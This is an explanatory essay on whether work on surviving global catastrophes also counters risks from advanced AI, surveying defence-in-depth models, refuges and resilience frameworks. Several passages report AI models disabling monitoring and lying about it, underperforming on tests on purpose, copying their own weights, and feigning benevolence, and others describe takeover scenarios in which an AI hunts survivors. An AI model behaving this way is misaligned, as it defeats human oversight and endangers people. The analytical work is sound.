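# Does work on preventing and surviving global catastrophes also address the risks peculiar to advanced AI?

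## What preparedness work does and what is peculiar to advanced AI

Preparedness work is anything people do in advance to prevent, respond to, survive or recover from global catastrophes, such as monitoring epidemics, stocking food or searching the sky for asteroids. AI-specific safety work is needed only because the hazard is an AI system. It includes giving the system the goals its makers intend and checking what goals it has. The two kinds of work are often unrelated. Tracking asteroids, for example, does nothing to give an AI system the right goals.

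A food reserve is harder to classify. If dust from an impact darkens the sky and harvests fail, the reserve feeds people until farming recovers. It might also help in an AI emergency. If a government had to switch off AI systems that ran the country's ports, warehouses and farm machinery, the shutdown itself could cause a famine, and several months of stored food would make that less likely. *No Place to Hide*, a study of which parts of the world would best withstand seven kinds of catastrophe, found that self-sufficiency in food is among the factors that help most often. The seven include nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and large cyberattacks but not AI, so how far the finding applies to AI emergencies remains an open question.

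### Catastrophe, the Singularity and loss of control

A global catastrophe is an event that kills or ruins a large share of people across the world. *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper on extreme warming, sets the threshold at the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. The distinction goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which separated global disasters that humanity could endure from those that would be terminal. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. His terminal category also includes futures in which people survive but humanity's potential is permanently thwarted, and a bunker would not obviously help against a catastrophe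 of that kind.

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Much of the worry about it comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine clever enough to design better machines could start a run of improvements that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Later writers called it the Singularity, a hypothetical period in which AI improves AI so fast that people can no longer predict or steer events. Its speed is uncertain even in theory. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes two opposing effects on the speed of improvement. Each improvement makes AI better at finding the next one, but the easy improvements come first, so the rest may be harder to find.

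Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The first edition referred only to "no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency framework on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". That difference also matters for preparedness. If people can regain control but suffer terrible losses in doing so, anything that helps them endure those losses has value, including stored food. The same food may prolong lives without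 reversing the outcome if control cannot be regained.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared definitions of "loss of control" from governments, companies and researchers and found no common one. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers much milder cases, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Experts also disagree about whether severe loss of control will ever happen. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never reach the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

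### How the question arose

In the early 2000s, several authors wrote about both human extinction and the Singularity. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists a badly programmed superintelligence alongside nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroid impacts. Bostrom recommended more money for asteroid mapping, as well as more epidemic monitoring, stockpiled antidotes and quarantine drills, reasoning that measures against ordinary outbreaks also work against engineered ones. He also wanted superintelligence developed early because he thought it could help against the other dangers. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume on many hazards that includes a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky (2008).

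By 2010 the matter had become one of where to send donations. A post on the forum LessWrong, *other existential risks*, took issue with the Singularity Institute, the organisation behind the 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues, which promoted research on "friendly" AI. The post's author went through five reasons that people gave for putting AI first:

- superhuman AI may arrive soon;
- a friendly AI would reduce every other risk;
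- humanity has to get AI right eventually in any case;
- risks from advanced technology get too little attention;
- the other disasters are unlikely to kill everyone.

None persuaded the author, who conceded that the first would settle the matter if true and asked for a quantitative comparison between work on AI and work on other risks. In 2014 the author added that the criticisms no longer applied to the institute. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with many hazards, avoided the choice by backing bunkers, asteroid detection and friendly AI as separate programmes. Working out whether one piece of work can serve several causes is a broader problem than choosing between them, and it requires an account of what each piece of work does.

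### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a 2020 paper by the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, gives the most widely applicable account of this kind. It identifies three points at which people could interrupt a process that ends in extinction. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens. Response keeps a catastrophe from growing into a global one. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or ruling out recovery. For an engineered pandemic, prevention might mean restricting access to dangerous pathogens, response might mean early detection and quarantine, and resilience might mean an isolated shelter.

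A hazard has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, so the probability of extinction is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the hazard causes a catastrophe within some period, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then kills everyone.

With invented numbers for a pandemic of c = 0.1, g = 0.5 and e = 0.02, p is 0.001. Shelters that halve e would lower p to 0.0005, as would any measure that halves c or g. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times each factor can be halved, rather than how many percentage points can be taken off it. A factor close to 1 is usually hard to halve. In their example of a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because the damage is global before anyone can respond, so money is better spent on deflecting the asteroid or securing food.

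If c and g stay the same but the hazard is an AI agent that hunts for survivors, with e = 0.95, the risk p is 0.0475. If shelters lower e to 0.9, p falls to 0.045, a cut of about a twentieth. This is proportionally smaller than the halving in the pandemic case, but the absolute reduction is five times as large because the initial risk was much greater. The example assumes that shelters could lower e at all against such an agent, which is the point people dispute. The formula alone also doesn't determine how to divide a budget between hazards, a problem that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open.

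The formula also leaves out existential catastrophes that people survive, because it counts only extinction, and it ignores side effects between layers or between hazards. In the paper's example, travel restrictions during a pandemic may slow research on a treatment but also hinder terrorists or a hostile agent.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify hazards by how they get past each layer. Three of their examples show how much this varies.

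| Hazard | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike | Natural | Damage is already global at the outset | Impact winter stops people growing food |
| Engineered pandemic | Malice by a small group | Spreads in many moderate steps | People carry it with them |
| AI agent that kills people to forestall interference | Harm nobody foresaw | One large jump, or a very rapid cascade | The agent seeks people out |

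The rows for the asteroid and the AI agent have nothing in common, which fits the opening example. But the table describes only one AI disaster. If an AI system released a pathogen, most of the pandemic's row would apply, and quarantine would be useful.

### Features that set advanced AI apart

People who think advanced AI needs its own kind of work usually point to some mix of five features. Each is open to dispute, and a few have partial counterparts in other hazards.

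An AI system, unlike an asteroid, may adapt to defences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that an agent trying to reach everybody can anticipate survival plans and counter them. Human enemies do this too, but the fear is that advanced AI would do it better than the people who planned the defence. Bengio and colleagues report early signs from the laboratory. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. Because of that instruction, the result is stronger evidence that models can do this than that they are inclined to.

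The system's goals may also be wrong in ways that tests miss. Sometimes developers train for a goal that poorly matches the one they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate. In other cases the system learns the wrong goal from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, a fault that nobody could have seen while the coin stayed in place. Testing is harder still when a model, unlike a virus, can tell that it is being tested and change its behavior. Bengio and colleagues say leading models now regularly detect tests. In some experiments models scored lower on tests of ability after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.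 Yudkowsky and colleagues described a stronger version in 2010, in which an AI with unsafe goals pretends to be benevolent until it is powerful, because people would otherwise destroy it.

AI and viruses can both spread by copying. Software can run in many places at once, and Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that by the time powerful AI exists there may be enough spare hardware to run many copies at high speed. Destroying one machine would then achieve little. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to new servers. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that models could not reliably complete every step of copying themselves in the real world, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. They supported this with test results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o,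 which are now old models, so their judgement is weak evidence about what current models can do.

A first failure with advanced AI may be final, but Bostrom said the same of every existential risk, because nobody learns from an error that ends the species. Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, makes a point more specific to AI. He argues that people could build a world-governing AI only once, because one with bad goals would stop anyone from building a better one. After a failed asteroid deflection, survivors could at least try again with the next asteroid.

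The last feature is that AI could help against other dangers. Bostrom's case for early superintelligence rested on this, and Turchin attributes to both Yudkowsky and Bostrom the view that friendly AI would help prevent all other risks. He also sees a circularity, since the best means of prevention is itself the main risk. AI is already helping on a smaller scale. Bengio and colleagues cite a Google AI agent that looks for unknown flaws in software and reportedly foiled an attempted attack in 2025. Biotechnology also yields both vaccines and weapons, but nobody expects vaccines to help against unrelated dangers such as asteroids.

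Many AI disasters would show only some of these features. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts several dozen scenarios by whether the failure comes before an AI system begins to improve itself, while it is improving itself, or after it has taken over the world. The damage in the earliest group may look much like damage from any other technology.

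### Five relations between two pieces of work

A preparedness measure can relate to the risk from AI in one of five ways, and which one applies may depend on the disaster.

Direct overlap means that the same work lowers both the risk from AI and the risk from another source. For example, disease monitoring, protective gear and rapid vaccine development reduce deaths from an engineered virus, whether an AI system, a person using one, or someone without AI released it. This extends Bostrom's point about epidemics to those that AI helps cause.

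Some defences against other catastrophes also help against advanced AI, but only if people build them to a higher standard. A pandemic shelter has to keep a virus out, while a shelter against an agent that searches for survivors would also have to stay hidden and run without any network the agent could enter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges with a permanent crew might add resilience against both. Likewise, an ordinary backup of records or computer systems may survive a power cut, but only a copy kept offline is out of an intruder's reach.

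Overlap is indirect when preparedness work makes an AI-specific measure feasible but does not itself stop the AI system. The food reserve that lets a government switch off its automated ports is one example, and resilient foods, which people can produce when sunlight or ordinary farming fails, could serve the same purpose. The benefit may also be more general. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, argues that a civilisation that avoids or copes with lesser catastrophes will have more resources, better coordination and more foresight when it faces a threat of extinction. The argument is plausible, but it does not measure the benefit or indicate how large it would be for AI in particular.

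No overlap is the relation between asteroid tracking and alignment.

Preparedness work and AI safety conflict when work that lowers one risk raises the other. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI can make disaster forecasting and emergency response faster and more accurate. Emergency planners therefore have good reason to connect it to power grids and communications and let it act without waiting for approval. But Bengio and colleagues also list three features of an AI system's surroundings that bear most on loss of control: the importance of the connected systems, the access the AI has, and the actions it is permitted to take. A planner who gives an AI system authority over the grid may restore power sooner after a storm, but also increases the damage a misaligned system could do.

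## The view that survival work cannot help against advanced AI

Some writers on AI hold that almost nothing people build to withstand other catastrophes would help against a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. They want people to work on the AI system itself or on making sure that nobody builds it. Yudkowsky (2006) gave an early and full statement of this view in a draft chapter on AI, later published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic.

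The case for this view has three parts. The first is that a superintelligent opponent would get past every layer of defence, and the second is that nobody would then remain to learn from the failure. The third is that a safe superintelligence would deal with the other risks, so work on AI should come first. People can accept some of these claims without the others. Bostrom argues for the second and third but also wants more money for epidemic control and asteroid mapping, so he does not think preparedness is useless.

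### An opponent that gets past every layer

Yudkowsky thinks the right way to judge the power of intelligence is to compare humans with other species. Many people instead picture a brilliant but penniless professor and conclude that intelligence is no match for money or a gun. But human intelligence produced both, and nothing about early humans would have warned other animals that guns and money were coming. People beat lions and wolves without growing better claws because, as Yudkowsky puts it, "We invented the battleground." He also sees no reason why AI should stop improving once it reaches the human level.

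On this account, prevention, response and resilience each fail for a different reason. Prevention fails because people can block only the ways an AI could do harm that they have thought of. Response fails because it takes too long. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, so that one week gives it more than 19,000 years of thought. He suggests that it could use proteins from commercial laboratories to build its own manufacturing technology in about a week, though he admits that the details are guesswork. His main point is that an agent blocked on one path will look for another, and will combine small capabilities much as an intruder combines minor software flaws to take over a computer.

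Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that resilience fails because people need resources that an AI may put to other uses, even if it is not hostile. An AI with access to data networks and robots could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and people would probably die because the AI had a better use for that energy than keeping them alive. Stored food would not help if an AI took the planet apart for its matter. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

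The remaining defence is not to build such a system. Yudkowsky said so in the chapter, although at the time he hoped researchers would build a safe superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

All of this assumes an AI system far above human ability. Yudkowsky makes that assumption partly for an engineering reason. Engineers who certify a bridge for 30-ton vehicles build in a safety margin, so they do not need to know exactly what weight would break it. Yudkowsky treats unlimited power as a similar margin. He argues that if an AI would hurt people once it had unlimited power, its design is wrong, even if it never gets that power.

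Assuming the worst about an AI's abilities is sensible when designing one, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether a quarantine or a shelter would work, because that depends on what the AI can probably do. A weaker system might fail at one step of its plan, attract attention, or need months to gather equipment, and any of these would give defenders a chance. People also disagree about whether physical limits would slow even a superintelligence.

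### An opponent that can choose its route

Unlike a virus, even a moderately capable opponent can change its plan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an opponent has one attempt and could release a pathogen with a 30 percent chance of success, attack the power grid with a 20 percent chance, or provoke a war with a 10 percent chance. If it knows these odds, it will release the pathogen.

Now suppose that better disease defences cut the pathogen's chance of success to 5 percent. The opponent attacks the grid instead, so its chance of success falls only from 30 to 20 percent. If a natural outbreak also had a 30 percent chance of causing disaster, the same defences would cut that risk to 5 percent, because there would be no opponent to switch to the grid.

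Much of the spending on disease defences is also wasted against this opponent. Once the chance of a pathogen attack succeeding has fallen to 20 percent, attacking the grid is just as attractive, so making the pathogen less likely to succeed achieves nothing more. To hold the opponent's overall chance of success to 5 percent, defenders would have to reduce its chance on all three routes to that level.

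Defenders would also have to know what the routes are. If a fourth route that nobody has thought of has a 25 percent chance of success, the disease defences lower the opponent's chance by only five points. If it has a 90 percent chance, the defences achieve nothing, because the opponent would never have chosen the pathogen. Yudkowsky's account of intelligence amounts to a claim that a superintelligence will always have a route like this.

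Other assumptions about the opponent give different results. The table uses the original three routes and shows the effect of lowering the pathogen's chance from 30 to 5 percent.

| Type of hazard | Chance of disaster before | Chance of disaster after | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak that can come only by the pathogen route | 30% | 5% | 83% |
| Opponent that knows the best route and has one attempt | 30% | 20% | 33% |
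| Opponent that picks one route at random | 20% | 11.7% | 42% |
| Opponent that tries all three routes, each succeeding or failing independently | 49.6% | 31.6% | 36% |

An opponent that has to guess loses more from the disease defences than one that knows the odds. An opponent that can try everything is the most dangerous of the four hazards, but the calculation ignores the possibility that a failed attempt may give it away. The defences help in every row. They become worthless only when the opponent has a better route that they do not affect, so the disagreement is largely about how likely a particular AI system is to have one. The assumption that it does needs evidence if the system is not much cleverer than the people defending against it.

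### What refuges can withstand

Refuges are a good test of the separation view because they only have to keep some people alive, not stop an attack. Turchin calls preventing a catastrophe Plan A and surviving it Plan B, and he divides survival into resilience, escape and hiding. His hiding places include underground bunkers, ships and Antarctic settlements. He thinks they would help in only a small range of catastrophes, such as a medium-sized asteroid impact or some biological disasters.

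Turchin's preferred hiding place is an old nuclear submarine. In an earlier analysis, he and Green described eight stages of such a project, costing from $1 million to $100 billion and taking 5 to 30 years to prepare. He also cites other contributors to the study of survival, including Beckstead, who asked how much refuges could help people recover from a global catastrophe; Maher and Baum, who wrote about adaptation and recovery; and Jebari, who looked for a robust way to reduce existential risk. Turchin does not say that any of them proposed a refuge that would defeat a hostile AI.

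In a pandemic, people in a refuge have to avoid infected visitors and supplies until the outbreak ends. A submarine at sea suits this well because a virus cannot search for it. If dust or soot darkens the sky, the refuge needs food, heat and power until sunlight returns. Secrecy then matters little, though the refuge may need to hide from hungry neighbours. Both dangers fade, so the people inside can plan when to come out.

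An AI trying to kill everyone would not fade as a pandemic does. It could look for a refuge by searching shipping records for unusual food deliveries, detecting waste heat, or reading the builders' messages. The refuge would have to stay hidden for as long as the AI remained in power. Suppose each refuge has a 10 percent chance per year of a fatal breach, whether by infection or discovery. It would then have an 81 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of lasting through a two-year pandemic, but only about a 0.5 percent chance (0.9^50) of lasting 50 years while an AI searched for it.

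Building more refuges helps, but if ten refuges face the same odds independently, the chance that at least one lasts 50 years is still only about 5 percent. The figure is probably lower against an AI that is searching for them, because finding one refuge could reveal where the others are. People could try to lower the yearly risk by keeping fewer records and cutting all network connections, but they would have to do so before the AI could read the existing records.

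Hiding would not protect people from an indifferent AI that uses up the planet's energy or materials, since it would destroy their refuge without looking for it. Leaving Earth might not help either. Turchin thinks space settlements protect well against asteroids but do very little against an AI that can travel along communication lines. He thinks a Mars colony, which Elon Musk has proposed as a backup for humanity, would be expensive, fragile and useful against very few risks.

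Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are more hopeful, and think that isolated, permanently staffed refuges might add some resilience against an AI agent. Their claim is easiest to defend when the attack is limited. If an AI system releases a pathogen and people then switch the system off, the refuge only has to protect against the pathogen, which is what it was built for. A refuge would also help if the AI could not search remote places or had no reason to. The case for refuges is very weak against a superintelligence that controls the world and wants everyone dead.

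For a catastrophe that would be certain if nobody acted, Turchin estimates that some version of Plan A has a 10 percent chance of preventing disaster and Plan B has a 1 percent chance. These are personal guesses that lump all hazards together, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular. He still recommends preparing both plans at once. Some refuges are cheap and add no new danger, and he thinks they may in some situations give more protection for the money than prevention does.

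### Nobody left to learn from the failure

People have learned most of what they know about managing disasters from past ones. Bostrom observes that societies learned to handle poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics and wars by trial and error, because these happened many times and most people survived them. People cannot learn this way from an existential catastrophe, so they have to anticipate it and pay for precautions before one has ever occurred.

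The risk from advanced AI is harder to estimate because there is little to calculate from. Yudkowsky contrasts it with asteroid strikes, for which statistics give a small yearly probability, and with proposed physics disasters, which precise and well-tested theories can rule out. He also thinks ignorance is less dangerous than false confidence, because researchers who know they cannot build a safe AI may hold back, while those who wrongly believe they have built one will switch it on.

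A refuge normally avoids the problem Bostrom describes. After a pandemic, even a small group of survivors could keep records of what went wrong, rebuild, and guard better against the next outbreak. But if a hostile AI governed the world, people in a bunker might understand exactly what had gone wrong and still be unable to fix it.

People can still learn from less severe accidents. Bostrom notes that small meteorite impacts help people estimate the risk from large ones. A weak AI system that fails will normally leave almost everyone alive to study it, but it is uncertain how well the lessons would apply to a stronger system. In his published chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, Yudkowsky warns that evolutionary programming, which produces programs by random variation and selection, yields code that mostly does what people ask under the conditions they tested but may also do something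 else. A study of small failures would miss any behavior that appears only when the system becomes powerful.

### Whether safe AI would deal with the other risks

The argument for putting AI first starts from the fact that most other dangers return every year. Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume compares humanity to a person who does not age but can still have accidents. To live for a million years, that person would need a yearly risk of death very close to zero. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000, humanity's chance of surviving is about 90 percent over a century but only 37 percent over a thousand years. Preparedness work that halved the risk would raise the thousand-year figure to 61 percent, but the chance of lasting a million years would still be practically zero.

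Yudkowsky doubts that human institutions can ever be careful enough for this, since even the United States and the Soviet Union had close calls with nuclear war. He sees greater-than-human intelligence as the way out, but also as probably the most dangerous single risk. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest that an AI smarter than people could help eradicate diseases and avert long-term nuclear risks.

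The order in which technologies arrive matters because superintelligence would mostly do more to reduce the risks from other technologies than they would do to reduce the risks from it. Bostrom illustrates this with molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical ability to build machines atom by atom. He thinks destructive self-copying machines would be easier to make than a defence against them, so there would be a dangerous period before the defence was ready. Superintelligence would shorten that period by speeding up work on the defence. If nanotechnology came first, it would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allows one main exception, which is that nanotechnology could help people copy human minds into computers, and this might be a better route to superintelligence than AI. Yudkowsky argues similarly that people who survived nanotechnology would still have to face AI, but if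 they succeeded with AI first, they could use it to help with nanotechnology.

*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites two similar proposals. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also saw friendly AI as a defence against runaway nanomachines, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would guide humanity through the development of dangerous technologies. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) adds a reason that does not depend on AI solving other problems. An AI smarter than people would plausibly be better than people at preserving itself and its goals, so influencing those goals early could affect the future for a very long time.

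Another argument is that people who want to make AI safe must begin years before anyone urgently needs them. Yudkowsky bases this on research suggesting that outstanding work in any field takes at least ten years of effort. But he also warned in 2006 that a sudden $100 million for the subject would mostly attract scientists who rewrote their grant proposals to fit. If a field is short of people who can use money well, it can have first claim on talented researchers without receiving all the funding. The field is much larger now, so his warning is weak evidence about how much money it could use well today.

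All of this depends on the safe system arriving before some other disaster, and before an unsafe AI. The first condition can be written as a simple formula for the chance of getting through both the wait and the arrival of superintelligence:

P = (1 − r)^T × (1 − a)

Here r is the yearly risk of extinction from everything except superintelligence, T is the number of years until superintelligence arrives, and a is the chance that its arrival ends in extinction. With r at 0.1 percent and a at 20 percent, P is about 79 percent if superintelligence arrives in 10 years and 78 percent if it arrives in 30. Early arrival is slightly better, as Bostrom argued. But if the extra 20 years of research lower a to 10 percent, P rises to 87 percent and waiting is much better. Preparedness work that halves r during the 30 years raises P by a little more than one additional percentage point.

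These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how survival work can matter even to someone who believes that safe AI would eventually solve everything. Survival work reduces the danger of waiting while researchers make AI safe. This benefit is indirect, and it is small if the other yearly risks are small.

Turchin doubts the plan to have an AI take over the world to protect it. Such an AI would have to be a military AI at some stage, and it would have to work on the first attempt, which he considers very unlikely.

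In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse object that people cannot always leave problems to a future AI. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even if computing power stops growing and AI does not improve its own software. New weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled dictatorships could then force people to make hard-to-reverse decisions before a trustworthy superintelligence is available to advise them. The objection is strongest for problems that arrive early, and it does not show that an aligned superintelligence would fail to help with later ones.

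In the forum discussion of the paper, one commenter put the chance of an AI takeover at about 90 percent, given superintelligence, and argued that this outweighed everything else. Moorhouse replied by comparing a pessimist who puts the chance of takeover at 60 percent with an optimist who puts it at 1 percent. If the same effort is equally effective in AI safety and in other work, AI safety work is 60 times as valuable to the pessimist as to the optimist. Other work helps only if there is no takeover, so it is still about 40 percent as valuable to the pessimist as to the optimist (40/99).

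At 90 percent, the other work keeps only about a tenth of the value it has for the optimist. The commenter thought even this too generous, because the only way to avoid takeover was to stop building superintelligence, which would make the paper's other preparations redundant. That may be true of preparations for problems that superintelligence would bring, but not of preparations for pandemics, nuclear war or asteroids. If governments agree to the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, those dangers will continue with no safe superintelligence to remove them, and humanity will depend more on ordinary preparedness the longer the halt lasts.

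## The view that general defences also protect against AI

An AI system that set out to harm people would need a means of doing so, such as breaking into computers, releasing a pathogen, operating machinery or persuading people to act for it. Supporters of general defences argue that defenders can guard against each of these without knowing who the attacker will be. If a water company repairs a flaw in its control software, no thief, foreign state or AI system can then use that flaw. The argument depends on guarding against many means of attack, because an attacker that can choose among them will look for one left unguarded. It also depends on the AI not being so far ahead of the defenders that it always finds another.

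*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most systematic version of this view. It describes harm from AI as a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes a first harm, and the first harm leads to wider damage. Most policy on advanced AI acts on the first two steps, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Adaptation means reducing the expected damage while taking those two steps as given.

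People can reduce the harm from misuse of AI at three points. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal weapon designs. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff names and contact details private, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can defend itself by training staff to spot such emails and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. A remedy limits the damage after a theft. For example, if the company has stored false designs among the real ones, a buyer cannot trust what the thief sells.

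The gains multiply, as they do with prevention, response and resilience. If the company halves the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage from each success, total damage falls to an eighth of what it was.

Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will become more necessary as AI gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. A government that can supervise a handful of large developers can hardly supervise everyone who may eventually be able to afford a dangerous system. Some developers will also release models without safeguards, and thieves may steal models that have them.

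This reasoning applies much better to people misusing AI than to loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues discuss loss of control, but their example is a gradual one in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems to decide better. They suggest defences such as human approval for important decisions, audits and protection for whistleblowers. They also suggest alignment research, on making AI systems act as people wish even when people cannot supervise them well, so here the general scheme relies on AI-specific safety work.

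### Resilience in recent safety frameworks

Several major documents on AI safety now discuss resilience. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues define societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Their measures against cyberattacks cover these four abilities in turn. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, makes a break-in less likely. Dividing a network into parts keeps essential services running during an attack. Offline backups allow recovery, and reporting incidents helps other organisations prepare.

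Nearly all of these measures predate the current concern about AI. This supports the claim that they are general, but it also means most of the evidence for them comes from other hazards. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well the measures work against risks from AI.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, makes societal resilience a fourth area of research, alongside the 2025 edition's risk assessment, development of trustworthy systems, and control after deployment. It justifies this change by arguing that growing numbers of incidents show the limits of prevention.

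But the priorities differ by type of risk. For cyberattacks and for models that anyone can download and modify, the Singapore Consensus calls for resilience as well as prevention. For AI systems that resist oversight, it calls for better evaluations, alignment and control, and for ways to verify the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI. Stronger power grids and better hospitals can't replace these measures.

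Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, try to measure how prepared a country is. They separate its vulnerability, its ability to cope immediately after a shock, and its ability to adapt over the longer term. For cyber risk, vulnerability might include heavy reliance on digital services. Coping might depend on the number of security professionals and how quickly organisations install software fixes, while training new professionals would count towards adaptation.

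In a trial on Australia, Gandhi and colleagues identified weaknesses such as gaps in the cybersecurity workforce but did not attempt an overall score. They had no agreed standard of adequate resilience to compare the country with, and they could not find a cybersecurity index that published useful detail. They considered including loss of control but left it out because nobody had yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it. A country could therefore do well on every indicator without anyone knowing how it would fare against an AI system acting on its own.

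### Different reasons for wanting the same defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to speed up defensive technology because he takes the danger of superintelligence seriously. He calls this "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration", according to the cryptocurrency news site Bitcoinist. It is "differential" because he wants protective technologies to advance faster than dangerous ones.

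In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applies the argument to *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. In the bad ending, one of two, a misaligned AI secretly infects most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030 and sets them off together. Drones then kill the survivors, including people in bunkers and on submarines. Buterin objects that the AI gains enormous powers in this story while everyone else's defences hardly change, even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029 in the same scenario. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

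He argues that even a fair chance of failure might deter an AI that already holds a strong position from attacking. Suppose the AI values complete victory at 100, its present position at 80, and a failed attack at 0. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 80 percent, so defences that lower the chance from 95 to 70 percent would prevent the attack. But if the AI expects people to replace it soon, it may value its present position at only 10, and it would still attack at 70 percent. Deterrence therefore works best on an AI that values its present position highly and correctly estimates its chances.

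Buterin's argument also has three preconditions. Local authorities, whether human or AI, must run physical security and must not all depend on the leading AI. The leading AI must be unable to hack every defence at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He therefore opposes concentrating power in one supposedly safe AI and wants strong AI to be widely available. He still favours slowing the approach to superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on advanced hardware, to allow more time to build defences.

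The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour a similar policy, although their expectations about AI are nearly the opposite. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took decades to spread through it. They doubt that AI will suddenly escape human control and recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They also argue that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email may be an advertisement or a fraud, so much of the protection has to come from defences outside the model, such as email filters.

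Their case relies on people having time to notice problems and respond. Some recent evidence from cybersecurity casts doubt on that assumption. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues report that new AI capabilities abruptly raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. This shows that defenders' workload can increase much faster than organisations usually change, although many of those flaws may never cause harm and the finding does not mean that AI is beyond control.

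Some funders see resilience as a backup in case prevention fails. *Building global resilience to AI risks*, by the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, says it raises the "takeover threshold", the level of ability at which an AI system could disempower humanity. The paper suggests closing gaps in defences against pandemics and nuclear war that a hostile AI might exploit, and improving general disaster preparedness. It also suggests shutdown mechanisms and training officials to resist manipulation by AI, which belong partly to AI-specific safety work. Founders Pledge's own grant in this area, $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, pays for research on how the United States government could detect and respond to AI threats.

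Founders Pledge expects resilience to be easier to achieve than prevention because it can build on existing crisis management. That is plausible for power cuts and disease outbreaks, but less convincing for raising the takeover threshold, because nobody knows where the threshold is or how much any given measure would raise it.

One commercial argument for resilience rests on everyday accidents rather than catastrophes. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects accidents involving AI to become routine. A country that adopts AI first may gain less in the long run than one that adopts it later but loses less to accidents. With invented figures, an early adopter that earns 100 a year from AI and loses 60 to accidents nets 40, while a later one that earns 80 and loses 20 nets 60. Jackson deliberately sets aside extinction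 and concentrates on incidents well below the level of a national catastrophe. His argument could persuade firms to pay for resilience, but it gives them no reason to prepare for the worst cases.

### Cyber defence as a test case

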